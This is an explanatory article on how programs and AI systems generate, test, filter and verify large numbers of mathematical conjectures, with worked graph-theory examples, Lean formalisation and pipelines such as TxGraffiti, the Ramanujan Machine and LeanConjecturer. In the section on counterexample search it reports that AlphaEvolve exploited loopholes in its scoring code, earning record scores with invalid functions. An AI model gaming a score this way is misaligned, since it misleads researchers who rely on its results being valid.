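# Verifying and understanding large volumes of machine-generated mathematical conjectures

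## What are the stages between a generated claim and an understood one?

A mathematical claim is a precise statement about objects such as numbers, shapes or networks, and it becomes a theorem only once it is proved. Until recently, people supplied nearly all the claims and proofs, a few at a time. Computer programs now produce both in bulk. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, counts 722 mathematics papers that the AI company OpenAI released at once in October 2026. Experts need hours to check such papers and to work out what the correct ones mean.

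The mismatch shows up even at a small scale. Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians tested AI systems on ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own research, in a challenge called First Proof. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, the student Apoorva Panidapu puts the number solved at somewhere between six and eight, a range rather than an exact count because nobody graded the answers officially. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that the challenge drew more potentially viable solutions than either experts or automated tools could readily verify. He sees mathematics moving from scarce proofs to abundant ones. He says a proof has to go through generation, verification and "digestion", in which a correct proof becomes shared human understanding.

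### Conjectures, counterexamples and proofs

A conjecture is a precise statement that a person or program proposes without a proof. Conjectures can be about graphs, for example, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Its clique number is the size of the largest group of points with a line between every pair. Both are invariants, numbers that do not depend on how one draws or labels the graph. Both numbers are 3 for a triangle and 2 for a square. A program that computed them for small graphs might well propose that every graph's chromatic number is at most its clique number.

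A counterexample is an object, or a family of objects, that shows a general statement to be false. Here the counterexample is the five-cycle, which has five points in a ring, each joined to its two neighbours. No three points are all joined to one another, so the clique number is 2. Two colours would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of points, so the chromatic number is 3. Since 3 is more than 2, the conjecture is false. Yet it holds for all 18 graphs with four points or fewer, and for 33 of the 34 graphs with five points.

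A proof is an argument that covers every case at once. The reverse of the false conjecture, that every graph's clique number is at most its chromatic number, has a very short proof. No two points of a clique can share a colour, so any colouring needs at least as many colours as the clique has points.

Mathematicians write most proofs this way, as prose with some symbols, and leave the routine steps to the reader, which leaves room for subtle mistakes. According to OpenAI's account of his views, Tao worries that AI makes this worse by producing arguments that look polished but whose weak steps are hard to spot.

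### Proof assistants and formalisation

The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes the stricter alternative, a formal proof, which has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could do this by hand in principle, but it takes so many steps that in practice computers do it.

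The software for this job is a proof assistant, and the most important one here is Lean, which is also a programming language. A very small Lean proof is `theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`. The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it, and `rfl` works as the proof because both sides compute to the same value. If the 4 were a 5, Lean would reject the line. The kernel, a small part of the program that users have to trust, makes the final decision. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues for cross-checking with them because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

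Formalisation is the translation of a statement or proof into a language such as Lean. "There are infinitely many prime numbers" becomes `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p`, which means that for every whole number n there is a prime p at least as large. The English sentence contains no n, so the translator had to find an equivalent statement. A poor choice produces a misformalisation, a formal statement whose meaning differs from the original's. Without `∧ Nat.Prime p`, for example, the line would mean only that for every whole number n there is a whole number at least as large. This is trivial, since n itself will do, but Lean would still accept a proof of it.

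People can formalise a statement long before anyone can prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on a single line. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) formally stated the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before a proof existed.

Proofs take much more labour. For a long one, somebody first draws up a "blueprint", a map of the intermediate statements and how they depend on each other. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the designer of a blueprint for a theorem on how primes become rarer says that software engineers with a few hours to spare at the weekend volunteered to take one goal at a time. According to Panidapu, formalising a proof usually takes from a few weeks to more than a year. AI systems have begun to shorten that.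 In 2025, Gauss, an agent from the company Math Inc., formalised a strong form of the same theorem on primes in three weeks, though it relied on definitions that people had already set up.

### Four statuses

With these terms one can sort claims by the evidence behind them.

| Status | Evidence that earns it | Who or what supplies the evidence | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
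| Generated | A precise statement | A program | The claim may be false, old or pointless |
| Tested | A search for counterexamples that found none | A program working through examples | A counterexample may lie outside the search |
| Verified | A checked proof or a checked counterexample | Expert readers, or a proof assistant together with people who vet the formal statement | The check may have a flaw, and nobody may know why the claim holds |
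| Understood | An explanation that lets people use and extend the result | Mathematicians, through papers, talks and later work | Experts may disagree on how much explanation is enough |

The step that outsiders most often underestimate is the one from tested to verified, because a long run of successes feels like proof. For example, when xⁿ − 1 is factored as far as possible over the integers, one of the factors is the nth cyclotomic polynomial. A computer check found that, for every n below 10,000, no other factor had a larger coefficient, ignoring signs. The pattern fails at n = 14,235, where the largest coefficient in the cyclotomic polynomial is 2 and another factor contains a 3. The tested cases gave no limit on how large n could be at the first failure.

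A theorem that comes with Lean code is not necessarily verified. If an AI system wrote the code, Xena recommends further tests before counting the theorem as checked. For many of the October papers, nobody had run these tests systematically by mid-November.

The Riemann hypothesis is now the clearest case of a claim that has been verified but not understood. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formalised mathematics) certified both the statement and the proof as correct, and said they looked forward to the work of explaining the new ideas in it. That work has hardly begun. According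 to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments himself. The Clay Mathematics Institute will pay its million-dollar prize for a proof only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

A second proof of the same hypothesis was circulating that month. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI assistance, and that mathematicians were still working through it in late November. Masullo's proof was in human language, while the other was far longer and no person could read it through, yet the other was verified in a day. How quickly a proof gets checked seems to depend much more on its form than on its length. One theorem can also have several proofs at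 different stages, so it matters which proof a report of "verified" refers to.

The stages also don't have to come in order. Earlier in 2026, Claude was asked to attack the Riemann hypothesis and produced a lesser result about the zeta function. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians studied the argument to see what was new in it while a colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version. Human experts have also worked through an AI proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker relative of the full one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) treats this as the exception among recent AI proofs.

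One practical sign that a result is understood is that somebody else builds on it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample was an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than the square grid. Soon afterwards the mathematician Will Sawin published a refinement with an explicit bound, as Panidapu recounts. A certificate of correctness would not have been enough for this, because Sawin had to see which part of the construction could be improved.

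### True, new and worth knowing

None of the four statuses shows whether a claim is new. The inequality between clique number and chromatic number is true and has a one-sentence proof, but a program that rediscovered it would add nothing because it is already in textbooks. Evidence of novelty comes from searching what people already know, which a proof checker does not do.

Developers of AI research systems often omit that search, or at least do not report it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of 24 such systems and found that only 38% reported any method of checking novelty. Most of those systems do research in machine learning, not mathematics. Ding and colleagues also treat the figure as a rough indication, because their two coders agreed less well on novelty than on simpler items such as whether the code was public.

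A claim can be true, proved and new without being significant. The equation 48,271 × 90,533 = 4,370,118,443 is true, a computer can prove it instantly, and quite possibly nobody has printed it before, but nobody needs it. A program can generate such truths without end, so the number of verified new theorems is a poor measure of how much mathematics has advanced.

The Riemann hypothesis is the opposite case, because hardly any of its significance lies in the answer itself. Most mathematicians had believed it for decades, and hundreds of papers and books already explored what would follow from it. A proof turns those conditional results into theorems, which is a large gain. But much of the hope attached to the problem was that a solution would need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant fields. Understanding AI concluded shortly after the announcement that the proof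 was too long and rough to tell whether it contained either. Although the proof has been verified, judging its significance has to wait until mathematicians understand it.

### Why filtering does not clear the queue

The obvious response to too many claims is a filter, meaning any automatic step that discards claims before a person sees them. Two small formulas, with numbers invented for illustration, show how much a filter helps.

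The first describes the backlog, the pile of claims that have passed the filter and wait for a human reviewer:

monthly growth in backlog = (claims generated × share passing the filter) − review capacity

Suppose a program generates 1,000 claims a month, the filter lets 10% through, and the available experts can review 20 a month. The backlog then grows by 80 claims a month. After a year, 960 claims are waiting, which is four years' work for the same reviewers. To keep the backlog from growing, the filter would have to let through no more than 2% of claims, or 1% if the program doubled its output.

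A harsher filter is no use if it throws away the good claims, so the second formula looks at what passes. Precision is the share of claims passing a filter that are worth having. Write b for the share of all generated claims that are worthwhile, s for the share of worthwhile claims that pass, and f for the share of the rest that pass as well. Worthwhile claims that pass make up bs of the total and worthless ones (1 − b)f, so

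precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 1% of claims are worthwhile (b), and the filter passes 90% of worthwhile claims (s) and 5% of worthless ones (f). This is a good filter by most standards. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are worthwhile and 90 of those pass. Of the other 9,900, 495 pass. A reviewer therefore receives 585 claims, of which 90 are worthwhile, a precision of about 15%. Precision is this low because worthless claims were so much more common to begin with.

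Even a base rate of 1% may be too high for some kinds of claim. Maier (2026) remarks in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that purported proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. For machine-generated claims, the rate surely varies a great deal with the program and the subject.

The formula also shows that when worthwhile claims are rare, nearly all the gain in precision comes from rejecting more of the bad ones. Raising s from 90% to 100% lifts precision only to about 17%, while cutting f from 5% to 1% lifts it to about 48%. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* quotes a similar rule of thumb from Tao, that the amount of automation one can profitably use before the output becomes slop is roughly proportionate to how stringent the verification is.

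The effects that the two formulas describe are most severe when combined. At the original rates, 58 or 59 of every 1,000 claims generated in a month would pass the filter, and about nine of those would be worthwhile. Reviewers who can read 20, and can't tell in advance which to pick, would find about three of the nine. The other six would join the backlog, along with 32 or 33 claims that aren't worthwhile.

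## How do machines produce so many conjectures and counterexamples?

In the late 1950s, Hao Wang's Program II was already writing out more formulas than anyone could use in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The hard part was finding the interesting ones, as Davila (2024) recounts in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician stored mathematical concepts as short programs, altered the programs to get new concepts, and used hundreds of rules of thumb to choose which ones to pursue. Lenat claimed that it had rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Critics replied that he had read too much into its output. He later conceded that any system that wrote enough short programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as sophisticated concepts.

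Most of the productive programs since then have attempted less. They take the concepts as given and fill in a template.

### Inequalities from a table of graphs

Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti in the mid-1980s. According to *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021), it was the first program whose conjectures led to published research. Graffiti stores a collection of graphs and calculates many invariants for each. The user picks one invariant as the target, and the program builds expressions from the others using a fixed set of operations. It then tests whether the target is at most (or at least) the expression for every stored graph, and drops the candidate at the first failure. Another rule, the Dalmatian heuristic, keeps a candidate that passes only if it adds something to the conjectures already saved.

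TxGraffiti, which Davila has developed since 2016, calculates the whole table first, then fits inequalities to it. Davila illustrates the method with nine small graphs. Two of the invariants are the independence number α, the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them, and the matching number μ, the size of the largest set of lines in which no two share a point. A graph is regular if every point has the same number of lines.

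| Graph | Regular? | μ | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path on three points | No | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Square | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Square with one diagonal | No | 2 | 2 |
| Four points with all six lines | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Two groups of four points, with every line between the groups | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Star with three rays | No | 1 | 3 |
| Two linked centres with two rays each | No | 2 | 4 |
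| Two triangles with a line between them | No | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the user wants an upper bound on α in terms of μ for regular graphs. The template is α ≤ mμ + b, and the program chooses m and b. Many choices work (α ≤ μ + 100, for example), so TxGraffiti looks for the tightest one. It minimises the sum of the gaps mμ + b − α over the rows for regular graphs, while keeping every gap nonnegative. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are linear.

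For the four regular graphs, the gaps add up to 9m + 4b − 8. The triangle requires m + b ≥ 1, the square requires 2m + b ≥ 2, and the graph with two groups of four requires 4m + b ≥ 4. The graph with all six lines requires 2m + b ≥ 1, which follows from the square's condition. This sum is smallest at m = 1 and b = 0, so the program's conjecture is that α ≤ μ for every regular graph. The two sides are equal in three of the four rows. Davila calls the number of equal rows the touch number and ranks conjectures by it.

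TxGraffiti made this conjecture from a much larger table, and mathematicians later proved it for every regular graph with at least one line. The result is useful because the independence number is hard to compute in general, while the matching number is easy to compute.

The same procedure can just as easily produce a false conjecture. Without the restriction to regular graphs, the linear program has several equally good solutions, one of which is α ≤ μ + 2. All nine rows satisfy this inequality, so the fitting step cannot distinguish it from the good conjecture. But it is false, because a star with four rays has α = 4 and μ = 1.

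The working table holds a few hundred graphs, which Davila has collected over several years because they are extreme cases or refuted an earlier conjecture. Computing the table takes 30 to 60 minutes. After that, a query about one target takes minutes and often gives dozens to hundreds of inequalities that hold in every row. For example, a query that gives 100 inequalities in five minutes produces one conjecture every three seconds on average.

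According to Davila, Graffiti itself produced thousands of conjectures, but far fewer circulated. A conference audience heard the first 18 in 1986, and a running list called "Written on the Wall" grew to hundreds of numbered entries. By around 2001, roughly 80 publications had followed, with contributors including Paul Erdős and László Lovász. In 1988, Fan Chung proved the conjecture that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most its independence number. Other conjectures turned out to be false, and Davila's list of follow-up papers includes Noga Alon and Paul Seymour's 1989 counterexample to a proposed bound on the chromatic number. The number of publications therefore doesn't give a success rate, because a paper can address several conjectures and can refute them.

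Davila describes a selection of six TxGraffiti conjectures that people later proved. Some of the program's other conjectures are much easier to prove. One, a bound on how many points it takes to "dominate" a graph, follows from two elementary estimates, and its proof takes less than a page.

### Formulas from matching digits

The Ramanujan Machine, which a group at the Technion in Haifa introduced in 2019, produces equations instead of inequalities. It searches for continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside one another without end, whose entries follow a simple rule and whose value is an expression in a famous constant. One of its finds, for the constant e ≈ 2.71828, is

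e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …))))

The left side is about 3.78442. Cutting off the right side after the 5, the 6, the 7 and the 8 gives 3.8, 3.7857, 3.7845 and 3.7844.

Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019) describe the search in *The Ramanujan Machine*. The program first calculates many continued fractions to 10 digits and stores the values in a table for instant look-up. It then calculates many simple expressions in the chosen constant, such as e/(e − 2), and looks each one up. When two values match, it recalculates both to more digits and discards the pair if they no longer match. The group tested its conjectures to up to 2,000 digits.

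The look-up table makes this search feasible. With a million fractions and a million expressions, comparing every pair would take a trillion comparisons, but filling the table and looking up values takes only about two million calculations. The extra digits are needed to reduce chance matches. If two unrelated values agree to 10 digits about once in 10 billion tries, a trillion pairs would produce about 100 coincidences. Raayoni and colleagues estimate that for a billion candidates and more than 50 digits, the probability of a chance match is below 10⁻⁴⁰. False conjectures should therefore be much rarer here than among table-based inequalities. Matching digits still don't explain why a formula holds, and the group says that accuracy can't replace a proof.

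There seems to be no complete count of how many of the machine's conjectures have been proved. *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine* (Yamamoto, 2024) proves 38, the largest batch. The preprint *The Domb Apéry-limit and a proof of the Ramanujan Machine conjecture Z2* (Shvets, 2026) gives a proof of another, still open in 2020, about ζ(3), the sum of 1/n³ over all positive whole numbers n. If that proof is correct, the total is at least 39. It is probably higher, because other mathematicians proved several formulas soon after the first release, including the one for e above, and *A Rigorous Proof of a Ramanujan Machine Identity for −π/4* (2026) deals with another. Some of these may overlap with Yamamoto's 38.

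Counting formulas overstates how much separate mathematics they contain. Thirty-one of Yamamoto's 38 formulas are special cases of a single theorem. The machine also generated hundreds of formulas for e, and *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023) describes how generalising them into families led to one underlying structure.

Proof is no longer the slow step for simple formulas of this kind. In July 2026, the Ramanujan Machine Group (2026) published *The Ramanujan Challenge for AI*, which contains two open conjectures and eight formulas whose proofs the group had withheld. The group chose complicated formulas mostly because AI systems could immediately prove most of the simpler ones. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that the leading language models solved none of the problems from a single prompt when the challenge opened, but that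 many entrants had solved some of them by its close in August.

### New statements from old ones

Language models aren't limited to templates that people wrote, as Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine are, because they write statements in ordinary mathematical prose or in Lean. Researchers usually give the model some theorems, a paper or part of a formal library, ask for variations, and have it write each one precisely enough for a program to check the syntax. LeanConjecturer, for instance, does this with files from Mathlib.

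The inequality α ≤ μ for regular graphs, for example, could be varied in two ways that are about equally easy to write down. Dropping the word "regular" gives a false statement, since the star with three rays is a counterexample. Multiplying α by the smallest number of lines at any point and μ by the largest gives a theorem about all connected graphs with at least two points, which people proved while working on TxGraffiti's conjecture.

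Some systems also feed their results back in. Ding and colleagues mention self-play loops, in which a model proposes conjectures and tries to prove them, and a proof assistant checks the proofs. Such a loop can keep running without new human input.

More ambitious systems try to produce important conjectures. Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, found that simply asking a model for a new conjecture tends to produce reworded famous problems, routine extensions of known theory, or grand claims with nothing definite to check. Their system starts instead from existing evidence in an area, such as a stable numerical pattern or a chain of partial results. The model drafts candidates, a second stage scores them for depth, novelty and significance, and a third translates them into Lean. Lean accepted all 20 test candidates as well-formed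 statements, and two automatic tools failed to prove any of them. These results are weak evidence of quality, since a well-formed false statement would get the same result.

Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) write in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, a comment in *Nature*, that most AI-generated conjectures are trivial, already known or false, and that human experts still choose which to pursue.

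### Why the output multiplies

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) remarks that a computer can easily generate many plausible conjectures. This is mostly because the numbers of options for each part of a conjecture multiply. TxGraffiti solves a separate linear program for each combination of target, predictor (the invariant on the other side of the inequality), condition and direction. Davila's full table for the nine graphs has six numerical columns and four conditions such as "regular", which makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 240 linear programs. A table with 50 numerical columns and 20 conditions would give 98,000. Allowing two predictors in each inequality would add about 2.4 million more.

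A user can increase the number further by adding the square or logarithm of a column, or the larger of two columns, as a new column. The number grows faster still when a program builds whole expressions, as Graffiti does. Ten invariants and the four operations of arithmetic give 400 expressions with two invariants, 32,000 with three and 3.2 million with four, counting repeats such as a + b and b + a. Davila points out that such a search has no natural end, so the user has to impose a limit on time or complexity.

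The Ramanujan Machine's search space grows in a similar way. Suppose the entries of the continued fraction follow one polynomial of degree 2 and one of degree 4, with integer coefficients between −10 and 10. Each of the eight coefficients can take 21 values, which gives about 38 billion combinations. Widening the range to between −20 and 20 raises this to about 8 trillion.

However, these searches turn combinations into conjectures at different rates. A linear program of TxGraffiti's type always has a solution if any row meets the condition, so every combination yields some inequality. A continued fraction yields a conjecture only when its digits match something, which hardly ever happens. I expect a larger search to add many weak conjectures when it uses linear programs, but mainly to raise the computing bill when it uses continued fractions.

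### Counterexamples as a search for high scores

Programs looking for a counterexample can rarely try every object. Nineteen points have 171 possible lines between them, so there are about 3 × 10⁵¹ ways to draw a graph on them. Programs therefore score each candidate by how close it comes to violating the conjecture, and try to raise the score.

Take the conjecture that every connected graph with n points, where n is at least 3, satisfies

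λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

Here μ is again the matching number, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which tends to be larger when the graph has more lines. A natural score is the right side minus the left side, and any graph with a positive score is a counterexample. Among graphs with 19 points, the one with every possible line scores about −21.8, and a star scores exactly 0. A graph made of two hubs with eight rays each, both linked to one further point, has λ = √10 and μ = 2. It scores about 0.08, so the conjecture is false.

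The simplest way to improve a graph's score is to change one line at a time. AutoGraphiX, a program from the late 1990s, adds, deletes and moves lines in search of extreme graphs, and makes larger changes when no small one helps. In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021), Adam Zsolt Wagner instead used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. A neural network goes through the possible lines and decides whether to include each one. The program scores a batch of graphs made this way, trains the network to imitate the decisions behind the best ones, and repeats. Wagner refuted several published conjectures with this method, including the one above, for which he found a counterexample with 19 points.

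Wagner is also an author of the largest recent test, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve runs an evolutionary search over programs. It keeps a population of them, has a language model write altered versions of the better ones, runs and scores the results, and repeats the process with the highest scorers. In its usual mode, each program is itself a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a quick search through millions of objects.

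AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. Georgiev and colleagues also report the cases where it fell short. They aimed to include even problems they had tried only briefly, which makes their account more trustworthy than a list of successes would be.

One of the 67 problems asks for the largest constant that makes a certain inequality true for all non-negative functions. Any single function gives an upper bound on that constant. One explicit function gives π/2, about 1.5708, which mathematicians once conjectured was the answer. Numerical searches then found functions that give lower bounds than this, and by the time of the test the best upper bound was 1.50992. AlphaEvolve lowered it further, and with a cheap language model the model calls cost a few US dollars. That figure excludes the cost of running the searches and the researchers'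 time, which averaged up to a few hours to set up each problem.

A run can also produce an infinite family of objects. For some problems, the researchers scored each program on many sizes at once, which favours constructions that follow a general rule. One run gave slightly smaller Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) than previously known in a finite version of three-dimensional space, for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Other Google systems then proved the formula for the sets' size and checked the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for the systems to check in Lean, so the researchers checked it by hand.

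Expert advice made a large difference to the results. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the known construction until the researchers told it what size was achievable. It then found constructions of that size. The researchers consider it best at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. On many of the problems, it could improve the bound from only one side, because finding a good example doesn't show that no better one exists.

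Language models can also produce a counterexample as part of a written argument, as OpenAI's did for the unit-distance conjecture. When a program searches by score, the weak point is the scoring code. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in this code. For example, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the code tested it only at a limited set of points. A function that is negative between those points can get a record score without being a valid example, so someone still has to check that the example is valid.

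## How are false, trivial and redundant conjectures removed automatically?

Programs usually apply their fastest filters first, so that the slower ones have fewer conjectures to process. A typical program checks the syntax, tests the conjecture against stored examples, searches for new counterexamples and then attempts a short proof. It may also compare each conjecture with others and with known theorems. This comparison can be fast or very slow, depending on whether the program only looks at stored examples or tries to prove that one statement implies another.

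### Syntax

Language models can produce ill-formed conjectures, unlike programs that fill in a template, such as TxGraffiti. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 to write variations on the theorems in 40 Mathlib files. The model wrote only the statements, because models that also supplied the surrounding code often cited lemmas that don't exist. A separate program copied the necessary definitions from the original file and put a placeholder where the proof would go. A statement was well formed if Lean reported no problem other than the placeholder. Of 12,289 statements, 10,950 passed this check, which doesn't test whether a statement is true.

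### Stored examples and new counterexamples

Most of the effort in *AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, September 2026) goes into refuting conjectures. The system generates conjectures about graphs from a fairly small table and tests them on a much larger collection of 348,207 graphs. The collection contains all 273,192 connected graphs with two to nine points, 28,859 graphs from a public database called House of Graphs, and 46,156 from families with unusual properties. Computing up to 59 invariants for each graph took most of the project's 1.22 years of processor time. With these values stored, testing a conjecture on a graph only requires looking up a few numbers.

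Conjectures that pass are tested on randomly generated graphs and then with score-based search methods such as Wagner's. In a trial run with 3,959 candidates, the program refuted 1,249. The special families accounted for 865 of these, random graphs for 217, House of Graphs for 161 and the search methods for only six. The search methods were run only on conjectures that everything else had failed to refute, and Pastorek had not tuned their settings. Still, the result favours a good stock of awkward examples over score-based search.

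The program also adds each counterexample to the table from which it generates its next conjectures, so the same false conjecture should not recur. For the main experiment, Pastorek divided 45 target invariants among five separate runs. The first round of each run added 494 to 793 graphs to its table, and the second added 39 to 164. Each run stopped when a round added no graphs, which happened after five rounds in four of the runs and after nine in the other.

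By then the five runs had 8,281 surviving conjectures between them, and no run could refute any of its own. Pastorek then tested each conjecture on the counterexamples from the other runs, and 1,413 (17%) turned out to be false, even though they had survived a third of a million stored graphs and several rounds of searching.

Exhaustive testing is also practical only for small graphs. There are about 11.7 million connected graphs with ten points, 43 times as many as with two to nine points combined, and the number grows faster with each added point. The counterexample that Wagner's program found to the eigenvalue conjecture has 19 points.

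A false conjecture can even hold for hundreds of millions of cases before it fails. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Up to 10, exactly half do: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 (which is 2 × 2 × 2). Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails for some n, and the smallest such n is 906,150,257.

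### Short automatic proofs

If a program can prove a statement at once, the statement is true but probably not worth a mathematician's time, so a pipeline can discard it as trivial. LeanConjecturer does this with `exact?` and `aesop`, two of Lean's tactics, which are commands that build proofs. `exact?` looks for an existing theorem that gives the statement directly. Onda and colleagues also let it use conjectures from earlier rounds, so it catches repeats. `aesop` tries combinations of standard steps.

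| LeanConjecturer step | Removed | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model writes statements | – | 12,289 |
| Lean checks the syntax | 1,339 | 10,950 |
| `exact?` looks for a theorem that already gives the result | 6,820 | 4,130 |
| `aesop` looks for a short proof | 354 | 3,776 |

Most of the reduction comes from `exact?`, which removed 62% of the well-formed statements. This is unsurprising, because the prompt asked for as many theorems as possible that were similar to those in the file, with slight variations. From one file with a single theorem, the model wrote 412 statements, of which 108 passed every filter.

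Onda and colleagues call the 3,776 survivors non-trivial but warn that some may be false. LeanConjecturer never looks for counterexamples, and a false statement has no proof, so false statements pass both tactics. Several of the conjectures are about "semi-open" sets. A set of numbers is semi-open if removing its boundary points, then adding the boundary points of what is left, gives a set that contains the original. The group proved the conjecture that the union of two semi-open sets is always semi-open. An obvious variation, that their intersection is always semi-open, is false, but LeanConjecturer has no filter that would catch it. The numbers from 0 to 1 and the numbers from 1 to 2 are both semi-open, but their intersection is the single number 1, which isn't.

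The available evidence leaves a wide range for how many of the surviving conjectures are true. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, made 128 attempts at each of 192 topology conjectures from the pipeline. It proved 47, and 50 after extra training on the same conjectures. The other 142 may be false or just too hard for it. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) recounts an experiment in which language models proposed 792 conjectures about soluble groups, a class of algebraic structures. Only about 420 were distinct, and computer tests found counterexamples to all but 40 of those. LeanConjecturer's statements stay closer to known theorems, so more of them may be true. Its main purpose is also to supply practice problems for AI provers, where some false statements do less harm than they would among conjectures given to mathematicians.

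The true conjectures that remain aren't necessarily deep. The group's list of proved conjectures includes the statement that the empty set is "pre-open" (another variation on openness), and its proof is two short lines.

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) tests for triviality with six tactics, using time limits of 10 or 30 seconds, and finds that the result depends on how the statement is formalised. `aesop` may prove one formal version of a theorem in seconds, while another version takes more than ten times the limit. The filter can also discard too much. The tactic `norm_num` has a built-in shortcut for the irrationality of the square root of 2, so without an exception, the test would class this famous theorem as trivial. Porto therefore disabled `norm_num` for any statement containing the word "Irrational".

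Even a search time of several hours may be a poor measure of how hard a statement is to prove. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report that the program Prover9 needed several hours to prove one algebraic statement, but only 0.2 seconds with better settings. With a one-hour time limit, the first attempt would have failed and the statement would have been marked as hard.

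### The Dalmatian rule

Redundancy filters remove conjectures that may well be true but add nothing to the rest. The best known is the Dalmatian rule, which DeLaVina (2003) places in the 1990s version of Fajtlowicz's Graffiti. The program keeps a new bound only if it holds for every stored object and is sharper than every stored bound for at least one of those objects.

Suppose the program is looking for upper bounds on the independence number α of connected graphs with n points, using the matching number μ and the minimum degree δ, the smallest number of lines at any point. The candidates n − μ and n − δ are both correct. The first holds because each line of a matching has at least one end outside any independent set, so at least μ points lie outside. The second holds because a point in the set has at least δ neighbours, all of which lie outside.

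| Graph | n | δ | μ | α | n − μ | n − δ | n − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path on four points | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Four points with all six lines | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The bound n − μ is sharper on the path, and n − δ is sharper on the other graph, so both stay. The bound n − 1 is also correct, but it is removed because it is never sharper than n − δ. Every point of a connected graph with at least two points has a line, so δ is at least 1.

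If the program generates n − 1 first, it accepts it because there is nothing yet to compare it with. That conjecture becomes redundant when the program generates n − δ. *The Optimist* (Davila, 2024) quotes Fajtlowicz's explanation that Graffiti then removes the weaker conjecture from the list but stores it separately, in case a counterexample to the new one is found.

The rule is stricter in some programs than in others. TxGraffiti's code requires a strictly smaller value on at least one graph, as above. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) describes a stricter version, in which the new bound must equal the true value on a graph where no stored bound does. For example, two triangles joined by an edge have n = 6, δ = 2, μ = 3 and α = 2, so n − δ is 4 and n − μ is 3. If this were the only graph in the table and n − δ were already on the list, TxGraffiti's version would accept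 n − μ and the stricter one would reject it.

A program can also use the rule to decide when to stop. The system in *Conjecturing-Based Discovery of Patterns in Data* (2020) stops generating upper bounds once every example has a stored bound that is exact for it. With the two graphs in the table, that happens as soon as it has n − μ and n − δ. If a program keeps only bounds that are the single sharpest on some object, it can't keep more bounds than there are objects in the table. Larson and Van Cleemput point out that the rule works for numerical invariants of any kind of object, not only graphs.

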